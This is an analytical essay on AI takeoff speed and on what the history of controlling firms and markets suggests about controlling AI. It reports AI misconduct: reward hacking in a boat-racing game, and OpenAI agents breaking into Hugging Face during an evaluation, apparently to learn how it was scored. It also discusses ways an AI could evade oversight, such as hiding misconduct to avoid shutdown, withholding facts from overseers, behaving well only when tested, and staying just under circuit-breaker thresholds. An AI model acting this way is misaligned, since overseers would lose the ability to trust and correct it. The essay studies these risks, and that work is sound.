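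Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what determines how far a winner gets ahead. Hanson listed factors such as how much competitors can learn about one another's work, whether they share standards, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. He thought the main reason early farmers and factory owners didn't eliminate everyone else was that others could copy them. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursivity. This part of the debate concerns who benefits from a takeoff rather than how fast it happens. If every laboratory's discoveries leak within weeks, AI could improve extremely quickly without any laboratory pulling far ahead.

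### Growth with the same brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) stated his position more carefully. He asked what return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of further splits each split causes, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

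Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's example shows how much can depend on a small difference in returns and on how long each return takes to arrive, though he stressed that he was not claiming that minds behave like uranium.

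He described three possibilities for AI:

- In a fizzle (k below 1), each further gain takes exponentially more work. If w units of work yield log(w) units of improvement, 1,000 units yield about 6.91. Reinvesting those raises the yield only to 6.915, and it then hardly moves.
- In a combustion (k slightly above 1), AIs do a growing share of the world's research and growth speeds up gradually, because no single AI matters much beside billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
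- In an explosion (k well above 1, with short delays), an AI rewrites its own software or buys or steals time on existing computers. It can become far more capable before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

His main argument against extrapolating from the economy is that farming, science and computers made people richer, but nobody could use the wealth to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic algorithms. An AI could do all three, so he expected its growth curve to be much steeper than ours. He also argued that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, which counts against the fizzle. He called his version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

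The point about brains seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat past growth as an upper limit on how fast growth could be. But we can't infer from it how fast the new growth would be, because an AI that can edit its own algorithms might still run out of good edits quickly.

### Benthall's self-improving organisations

Sebastian Benthall questioned whether self-improvement is new. In his LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, he counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, along with its people. Such an organisation can hire analysts, buy more computing power and fund AI research. Benthall argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any person, if we judge them by the skills their goals require, and that they try to become more so. They therefore meet the conditions that are supposed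 to set off an intelligence explosion. He ends by warning that some of these organisations may have very inhuman motives, although the post's title implies that we needn't fear such an explosion.

Benthall was partly answering Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Muehlhauser had told him that organisations consist of people, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that many organisations already own computer systems that large.

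One commenter objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and linked to an article about the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that cities become more productive per person as they grow while companies become less so. Somebody answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Another participant thought that all systems with many parts, including computer clusters, must have this problem. A programmer disagreed and described a database that spreads its records over many machines. With five levels of directories, it could use more machines than there are atoms on Earth before lookups became impractical. Someone replied that the speed of light would cause trouble much sooner, and that many problems don't split up as neatly as a database.

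Diminishing returns don't rule out rapid growth. By one estimate, scientific achievement per person has been falling since the 1890s, yet science and industry changed more in the following century than in any before it.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to Benthall's organisations too, because they could improve almost everything about themselves except the people who did the improving. When Benthall wrote, their computers stored data and did calculations but didn't propose experiments. An AI company whose models write its code and help design their successors is still an organisation in his sense, but it is less constrained by this limit. His argument then supports the case for an intelligence explosion, since the first one might well take place inside a firm.

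### One model for both sides

Economists often describe research with a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in the 1990s. It makes the disagreement easier to state:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, we can take A to be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI work.
- L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.
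- λ measures how much additional researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.75, they make it only 68% faster, because they partly duplicate each other's work.
- φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Above zero, they make new ones easier. Below zero, they make them harder, because the easy ones are gone.

Suppose first that people do the research and their number grows at a rate n. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

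g = c · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

If φ is below 1, the additional researchers push this rate up by λn a year, while the rising level of technology pulls it down by (1 − φ)g. The two balance when:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

If λ = 0.75 and the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 6% a year when φ = 0.5 and 3% when φ = 0. In both cases, growth would stop if the number of researchers stopped growing.

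Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets the same machines do more research, so L rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes:

dA/dt = c′ · A^(λ+φ)

The growth rate is then c′ · A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is above 1, it rises as A rises, and growth explodes. If λ + φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it keeps slowing down. The table uses the same two sets of numbers, starts with a doubling that takes a year, and gives the length of each doubling in months:

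| Doubling | φ = 0, so λ + φ = 0.75 | λ + φ = 1 | φ = 0.5, so λ + φ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 14.3 | 12 | 10.1 |
| 3rd | 17.0 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 4th | 20.2 | 12 | 7.1 |
| 5th | 24.0 | 12 | 6.0 |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. This is impossible, so something the formula leaves out must limit growth. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any real system to slow well before that point and follow an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when this would happen for AI research.

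The threshold can be restated in terms one can measure. When φ is below 1, λ + φ is above 1 exactly when λ/(1 − φ) is above 1, which means that technology grew faster than the number of researchers in the human era. The example with 6% growth and 4% more researchers passes this test, and the one with 3% growth fails it. So we can learn something about an AI takeoff from the record of growth under human researchers, provided that λ and φ stay the same when machines take over, which Yudkowsky's objection in effect denies.

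Under the formula, a steadily growing number of human researchers produces exponential growth on both sides of the threshold, so we can't infer from centuries of living with such growth which side AI would fall on. This also weakens the reassuring version of the comparison with markets, in which the economy's exponential growth is the same kind of self-improvement that people fear in AI.

### When the economy was closer to exploding

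People may once have been in something like the AI's position, with research labour that rose with technology. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, over a very long period, world population had grown faster the larger it was. Hanson's data can therefore also be read as showing more or less continuous acceleration, without separate growth modes. The figures for early history are probably too poor to settle which reading is right.

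In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, a little over eight billion people were alive. Population growth had slowed since the 1960s because richer families chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. The failed prediction shows the danger of extrapolating any explosive curve to its end. It is also a reason to take AI seriously, because a company that makes money from AI can use that money to run more AI researchers, so better technology again leads to more researchers.

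### Whether ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on φ comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was not growing any faster. Each researcher was producing much less growth than before, so ideas had become harder to find.

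The test above gives different answers for chips and for the whole economy, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, as people often assume it does. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by roughly 7%, a ratio of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. In the whole economy, productivity grew by between 1% and 2% a year and research effort by about 4%, a ratio closer to a third. Chips therefore meet the condition for explosive growth even though ideas about chips became much harder to find. An economy improves more slowly than its fastest-improving part, much as Hanson would expect.

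Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power AI software needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the last decade, and that a more recent estimate is sixfold. The number of AI researchers can hardly have tripled every year for ten years, since that would be a 59,000-fold increase. If researchers are the input that matters, AI software passes the test easily. But researchers also need computers for their experiments, and the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. If experiments matter much more than people, the inputs may have grown faster than the results, and software might fail the test.

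The speed of a takeoff could therefore depend on how much progress a very large number of AI researchers can make with a limited number of experiments. It also depends on how much the gains improve AI's abilities, since the formula measures how much AI work a computer can do but not how good the work is. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective computing power as the last, exponential growth in that power produces only steady progress.

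### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Since 2025, direct evidence has supplemented the historical analogies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

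METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based largely on an index that combines many benchmarks and had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

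There are reasons for caution. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Well-specified tasks are also the kind AI does most easily. On the other hand, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore check the weaker part of the case but have to trust METR about the rest.

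The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much less clear from publicly released models alone. METR also reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

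Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. AI researchers speed up only the software. If each had supplied half of the old growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
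2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary increase might be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched that speed-up by hiring any number of people, because adding staff doesn't shorten work that has to be done in sequence.

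If this acceleration feeds on itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from a single doubling of speed whether it does, because in the formula a sudden increase in L raises growth immediately whatever φ is. If λ + φ is below 1, the burst then fades, unless companies add computers quickly enough to make up for it. We would need to see whether each of several further doublings of software efficiency took less time than the last, with computing power held roughly constant or adjusted for.

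Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and the threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra thinks, from her reading of METR's report, that the company had already met it.

### Google DeepMind and full automation

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Decrypt reported this in October, the same month the laboratory published Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Although the new model scored above the trend, the company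 credited this to more computing power and investment.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true, despite seeming to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research labour every year just to keep progressing at the same rate, and AI could supply much of that labour without speeding up progress. An interview is also much weaker evidence than an index, particularly when the speaker has a product to promote.

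The two laboratories may differ. Anthropic might rely more on AI for its research, or its index might give more weight to the kind of progress it made. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together would fit a real speed-up at one company and little or none at others. If so, Hanson's question about leaks becomes important, because Anthropic's lead will last only until other companies can copy what it has learned.

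Neither laboratory has fully automated research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do so. Full automation matters because, by Amdahl's law, any steps left to people limit how much the whole process can speed up.

### The effect on GDP

Hanson's forecast concerns the whole economy, so a speed-up inside one laboratory is weak evidence for it. The next growth mode he forecasts would require AI to do a large share of the world's work, and the first clear sign would be economic growth well outside its usual range. An AI laboratory could double its software efficiency many times before that happened. Most GDP comes from sectors such as housing, health care, shops and transport, and faster research affects them only after people have built machines, obtained permits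 and persuaded customers to change what they do.

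## What the control of firms and markets says about the control of AI

People fear a fast takeoff mainly because it might leave no time to correct a powerful AI. Companies and markets have outgrown their supervisors before, and people usually regained some control, but it often took decades. Whether people could do the same with an AI depends on what restrained those companies and markets, and whether it would also restrain an AI.

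### What restrains a firm

Yudkowsky attributes much of firms' restraint to their surroundings. A firm deals with other firms of its own size, governments, an opinionated public and trade partners it needs. According to Arbital, all of these consist of people running at the same speed as the firm's managers.

Courts can imprison a company's managers, though not the company itself. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, it paid billions of dollars in penalties, and an American court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. The threat of prison works because managers care about their lives outside the company. An AI that cares only about its goal has no such life to threaten. It may want to avoid being shut down, but that gives it a reason to hide misconduct as well as a reason to behave. Courts can instead punish the people who built the AI, but this helps only if those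 people can foresee and prevent what it does.

Competition restrains a firm's prices because customers can go elsewhere. It protects outsiders much less, and can even harm them, since a factory that cleans its smoke has higher costs than one that doesn't. Competition could restrain an AI if other AIs had similar abilities and different aims. But Yudkowsky argues that a small lead could become a large one. Suppose the second-best project is two months behind when the leading AI starts to think a hundred times faster than people. By the time the second project reaches that speed, the leader will have done as much thinking as a person does in almost 17 years.

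Regulators and auditors can inspect a firm's records, fine it or take away its licence. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk from December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross describes two ways they fail. Industries capture their regulators, partly because few outsiders understand a complex technology well enough to regulate it. Regulators also act too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, and by Stross's reckoning the web had been changing five times as fast as everything else.

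Both failures would probably be worse with AI, although an auditor can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and read everything it wrote, which nobody can do with a chief executive. But a model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test.

Firms also depend on workers and customers, though gradual disempowerment would weaken that dependence. Workers can refuse orders or talk to journalists, but if an AI were made of many copies with the same aim, there might be no copy that would do either.

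Most of these restraints depend on firms acting slowly. A company that plans to evade a law needs months of meetings, which gives its opponents time to find out. An AI that can plan and act within an hour could finish before a committee had met. For now, AI systems need their owners' data centres and electricity, so some of the restraints still apply to them.

### The East India Company

In 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. By 1765, their East India Company had defeated the rulers of Bengal and won the right to tax tens of millions of people. Its army later grew to around 200,000 men. When the rains failed in Bengal in 1769, the company kept collecting taxes, and the famine that followed killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million.

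The directors in London couldn't control their employees because a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta. The employees ignored repeated orders to stop fighting expensive wars and trading on their own account.

Parliament passed its first act regulating the East India Company in 1773, after the company ran short of money and asked for a loan. It set up a supervisory board in 1784 and ended the company's trading in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the Crown took over the company's territories the next year, 85 years after the first act.

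The British state regained control of the company because it was always stronger. It had the navy, it could refuse a loan or a new charter, and most of the company's officials hoped to retire to Britain. The people of Bengal had no such power, and they didn't gain control in 1858, when one foreign ruler replaced another. For AI, the case suggests that a state can recover control of an organisation that has grown dangerous, but only if the state keeps something the organisation needs. It also shows that the people who suffered may not gain any control themselves.

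### Tobacco

By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies told newspaper readers across the country that there was no proof that smoking caused the disease, and promised to cooperate with public health officials. One of the companies, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product," and the companies paid for decades of research and publicity to keep the question open.

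Governments and courts restrained the tobacco companies slowly. Cigarette packets carried warnings from 1966, and Congress banned broadcast advertising from 1971. In the 1990s, a paralegal who had worked on Brown & Williamson's files leaked thousands of pages, and lawsuits forced the industry to hand over millions more. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. No executive went to prison for the deception, but the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to less than 12%.

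This took more than four decades, and millions of smokers died in the meantime. It worked at all because scientists outside the industry could study the harm, a paralegal with inside access copied the files, and the companies had to obey the courts. An AI trying to spread doubt could write a different argument for every reader, and it might not keep incriminating memos that an insider could copy.

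### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators later found that an investment firm had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points.

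At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise. The pause worked almost five months before the regulators published their explanation.

The market already had circuit breakers, rules introduced after the crash of 1987 that stop all share trading when prices fall too far. They didn't trigger in 2010, because the fall never reached the 10% they required. Regulators lowered this threshold to 7% and added pauses for individual shares. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015, the new rules paused trading in individual shares nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

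This is the most encouraging of the three cases for AI, because it shows that people can control machines much faster than themselves by deciding in advance when everything must stop and having another machine enforce it. But the exchange owned the place where the programs traded, a five-second pause did little harm, and no program was trying to get around the rule. A superhuman AI could notice the threshold and stay just below it, or act somewhere without a circuit breaker.

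### Machines as junior officials

Regulation usually follows a disaster, as it did in 2010. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, notes that the United States also set up its stock market regulator after the crash of 1929 and passed new rules after the crises of 2001 and 2008. He expects AI regulation to follow the same course.

His reason is that markets, bureaucracies and machines are the same kind of system. They all reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, ticked boxes or bits, and find patterns without identifying their causes. A market, for example, prices wheat and Rembrandts in the same way. This makes such systems both powerful and obtuse.

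Bureaucracies command people to supply data, markets reward people for revealing it, and machines mostly use data the other two have collected. Danzig infers that controlling data is a way to control AI, because even a superintelligence would be powerless without information. He expects this to become harder as sensors and simulations give machines their own data.

Complaints that markets and bureaucracies are "artificial" faded as people got used to them, and Danzig thinks the same will happen with machines. He doesn't expect this of complaints about opacity, which depend on a person's role:

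| Role | Example | Tolerance for opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Someone stuck in an automated telephone menu | Fairly high. People mind more that the system doesn't understand them |
| User | A driver with an automatic gearbox | High. Hiding the complexity is part of the appeal |
| Partner | An officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine calls hostile | Low. The officer has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong |
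| Overseer | A designer or regulator | Very low. Overseers have to distrust the system |

The claim that people have always lived with markets as black boxes is true of people who buy pencils, but regulators make companies publish audited accounts so that someone can check what happens inside them.

Danzig's main proposal is to supervise intelligent machines the way armies and companies supervise new clerks. They train and examine a clerk, start with probation, review the work, and give or withdraw authority as the clerk's record grows. But they usually test a machine before they accept it, then assume it will keep working until it wears out. Danzig argues that this is not enough for intelligent machines, because they change and meet situations that no test covered.

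Danzig thinks the main difficulty is time. Armies took centuries to learn how to manage soldiers, and societies will have far less time to learn how to manage AI. Meanwhile, AI is changing the bureaucracies that are supposed to supervise it. He complains that societies spend far more on developing the technology than on training its users, and far more on training users than on training regulators.

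The proposal seems right for today's systems, but parts of the analogy are weak. In 2022 Danzig wrote that people still had a monopoly on conceptual thinking. That claim is hard to maintain after Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. A machine with concepts of its own can plan to deceive its supervisor, which a price can't. Probation also works partly because faking honesty requires sacrifice. A clerk who plans to steal after thirty years must first spend a career being honest, whereas an AI might give up almost nothing by waiting. A million copies of a model build up a record much faster than one clerk does, but they would all share any flaw the record missed, and unlike clerks they could all be promoted at once.

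### Contracts with gaps

Employers also have to get good work from people they can't always watch. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, with an employment contract.

A complete contract would say what the agent gets for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything and courts can't check everything. Designers of rewards have the same problem. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and mostly unavoidable, so designers should plan for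 them. They draw several lessons from economics:

- Rewarding what is easy to measure can damage what isn't. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed might make a self-driving car less willing to let others merge.
- The right to overrule an agent is worth little without the information to use it. An AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown would have a reason to withhold the facts that would make people press the switch.
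- Human intervention costs a badly aligned AI more than a well-aligned one, because it changes more of what the AI wanted to do. An AI's willingness to ask for guidance might therefore be a sign of alignment. But a clever AI could ask only when it had little to lose.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's most important lesson is that social norms and institutions fill the gaps in contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that other people would blame anyone who broke it and that the worker might lose money or the job, or feel guilty. A robot with the same contract as its reward function knocks the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI that can consult human norms and institutions as the worker does.

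Today's language models have learned a lot about such norms from human writing, so this part of the problem looks easier than it did in 2018. But the worker also cares about being blamed, and an AI that doesn't could break the vase even if it predicted exactly what people would think.

### What agents get away with

Economists can calculate how much an agent gains from a principal's ignorance. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 otherwise. Hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $20, and the principal sees only whether the project succeeds. If the principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure, the agent works hard only if:

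0.8b − 20 ≥ 0.4b

The bonus must therefore be at least $50. On average, the agent then receives 0.8 × 50 = $40 for work that cost $20. The other $20 is an agency rent. It would disappear if the principal could watch the agent work, or if rival agents were willing to pay $20 for the job.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson used the research on such rents to dispute a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems that seek influence gradually spread through the economy until people can't regain control. Hanson wrote that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures, which are usually moderate. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to justify that expectation.

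Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that human agents do betray their principals "to the utmost" when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that institutions or rivals will stop the AIs from doing the same.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched this literature, consulted economists, and concluded that it neither supports nor refutes Christiano's scenario. The AIs in the scenario may earn ordinary rents, like the $20 above. The disaster comes later, when they use what they have accumulated, and principal-agent models don't cover what agents do with their rents. The models also rarely include an agent more intelligent than the principal, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results.

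Employees of the East India Company, for example, made fortunes from private trade that their directors had forbidden, and some of them came home and bought seats in Parliament. A model of their contracts could have predicted that they would enrich themselves, but not that some would use the money to enter Parliament.

Carlier and Davidson add that people would soon notice if they couldn't enforce agreements with AIs, and would stop using them. One of their readers doubted this, and the conduct of the company's directors is a reason to share that doubt. The directors knew that their employees disobeyed them but kept employing them because the business was still profitable.

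Principal-agent theory may still be useful for AI agents that people can monitor and replace. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and argues that economists had already defined many of the concepts that AI researchers have recently given new names.

### The argument from survival

Humanity's survival through centuries with markets would be weak evidence of safety even if markets were superintelligent, hard to align and opaque, as the reassuring version of the comparison claims. Suppose markets had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year. Humanity would then have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of surviving 300 years, so three centuries of survival are good evidence against a risk much higher than 1% a year. But a risk of 1% a year would still add up to a 63% chance of extinction within a century.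 Also, people can only observe a record in which humanity survived.

Hardly anyone thinks markets threaten human survival, mostly because people know what restrains them. A superhuman AI might lack those restraints, so confidence in markets doesn't justify confidence in the AI. Survival is also a low standard for safety, since humanity survived the Bengal famine and the deaths caused by cigarettes.

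Yudkowsky uses the name "precedented therefore harmless" for the claim that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations because the two are alike. He considers it a version of what he calls the harmless supernova fallacy. By the same reasoning, a supernova would be safe because it is hot, like the campfires people have long lived with. He similarly objects to calling corporations superintelligences, because this invites people to judge an AI by an example that lacks the features they fear.

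The charge is fair against the title of the LessWrong post, but it doesn't undermine the post's narrower conclusion, at least for systems that are superintelligent only in the post's weak sense. The record also supports the more useful conclusion that people can benefit from systems they don't understand, as long as somebody can inspect and stop them.

### The accusers and their critics

Chiang's (2017) BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and gets better at it until it covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never ask whether this was a good idea, until he realised that corporations lack the same insight. The people who run them may have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. When Uber wanted more drivers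 with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang concludes that technologists who fear AI have created "a devil in their own image".

Scott Alexander replies in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that an analogy with capitalism is no evidence against the danger of AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He also rejects the psychological explanation for the fear of AI. The fear came from people such as Bostrom at Oxford before it reached Silicon Valley's billionaires, and anyone can invent a story in which scientists project their own faults onto what they study. Alexander adds that understanding people's values doesn't make a system care about them. Facebook's employees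 know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on this.

One of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang's essay is about capitalism and takes no firm position on AI. In *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist couldn't tell whether Chiang considered AI a problem. But Chiang does write that the fears about AI, though sincere, needn't reflect a real threat, so Alexander's reply seems fair.

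The economist also disputed Chiang's claim that the technology giants escape antitrust scrutiny, arguing that it already restrains them. Since then, the United States has sued Google, and in 2024 a judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The law does restrain such companies, but slowly, since the ruling came almost four years after the suit.

Stross makes a stronger argument from similar material. He calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs, whose common hidden goal is revenue. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil companies, road builders and insurers that depend on it. Car accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, but cars are much safer than they were in the 1930s because governments insisted on it. He argues that our methods for restraining corporations work badly against bribery and lobbying, and would work even worse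 against machines that change faster than the law. Stross doesn't expect a self-improving superintelligence, which he regards as a religious idea. But someone who does expect one can accept everything he says about regulation and become more worried about AI.

*The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) argues that talk of superintelligence protects the companies that build AI. Houser calls such talk an "accountability sink", a term from the writer Dan Davies for something that absorbs blame until no person is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Houser objects that the company presented a weapon it had built, and protected badly, as a mysterious creature it had discovered.

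She is right that a company shouldn't escape blame because its product acted on its own. But the agents' behaviour matters too. METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. A court can hold the owner of a dangerous dog liable for its bites without denying that the dog chose whom to bite. Talk of autonomy also hasn't prevented attempts to hold OpenAI accountable, since California sued the company over the attack in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

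Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to claim that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. This is a fair criticism of Chiang, who gives only brief reasons for doubting the danger. He argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, but as one of Alexander's readers pointed out, some of those forms would be dangerous. He also notes that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, are no use for physical tasks such as cooking scrambled eggs, but this limit of AI in 2017 is little evidence about later systems. Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't apply to people who worry about both corporations and superintelligence. For example, Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026) considers executives the greater danger but also calls for better AI safety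 and independent oversight.

The two dangers also overlap, because companies build the most powerful AI. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to benefit humanity, and *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines whether unusual legal structures hold them to it. Some of these structures give a company a public purpose in law or give trustees a say in how it is run. The paper finds that structure alone isn't enough, because it gives way under financial pressure, which grows as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public. This overlap is the best reason to take the accusers seriously even if superintelligent AI is the greater danger. Until an AI is powerful enough to escape its owners, they decide how carefully to test it and when to release it, and investors who want a return can influence both decisions.

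## AI agents organised as firms and markets

The companies that build AI may come to consist mostly of AI. Several researchers think superintelligence could arrive this way, as a huge number of AI agents that divide up work, hire each other and trade. Superintelligence would then be an economy, not just resemble one. What economists know about people would help us predict and control such a system only where the agents behave enough like people.

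### From AI services to agent economies

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected superintelligent abilities to come more from many separate services with limited tasks than from one agent with its own goals. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits. Some would do AI research, so AI could improve quickly even if no single system was improving itself. A translation service has little reason to resist being shut down, which makes this model less frightening than the single agent. But many customers want agents that pursue a goal for days without supervision, and AI companies now sell them.

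*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes what might happen when AI agents deal with each other directly. Suppose two people want to book the same holiday flat, and each has an AI assistant. The assistants bargain, and one pays the other in a digital currency to give up the flat. The assistant that gives it up then spends the money on something its user wants more.

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets for AI agents a sandbox economy. People may design one deliberately, or it may emerge without a plan. Its permeability is how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. By default, they expect an unplanned and very permeable sandbox economy, where a crash like the flash crash of May 2010 could spread from agents to people. A separate currency for agents might contain the damage. But agents are useful only if they can affect the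 outside world, and no single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy becomes.

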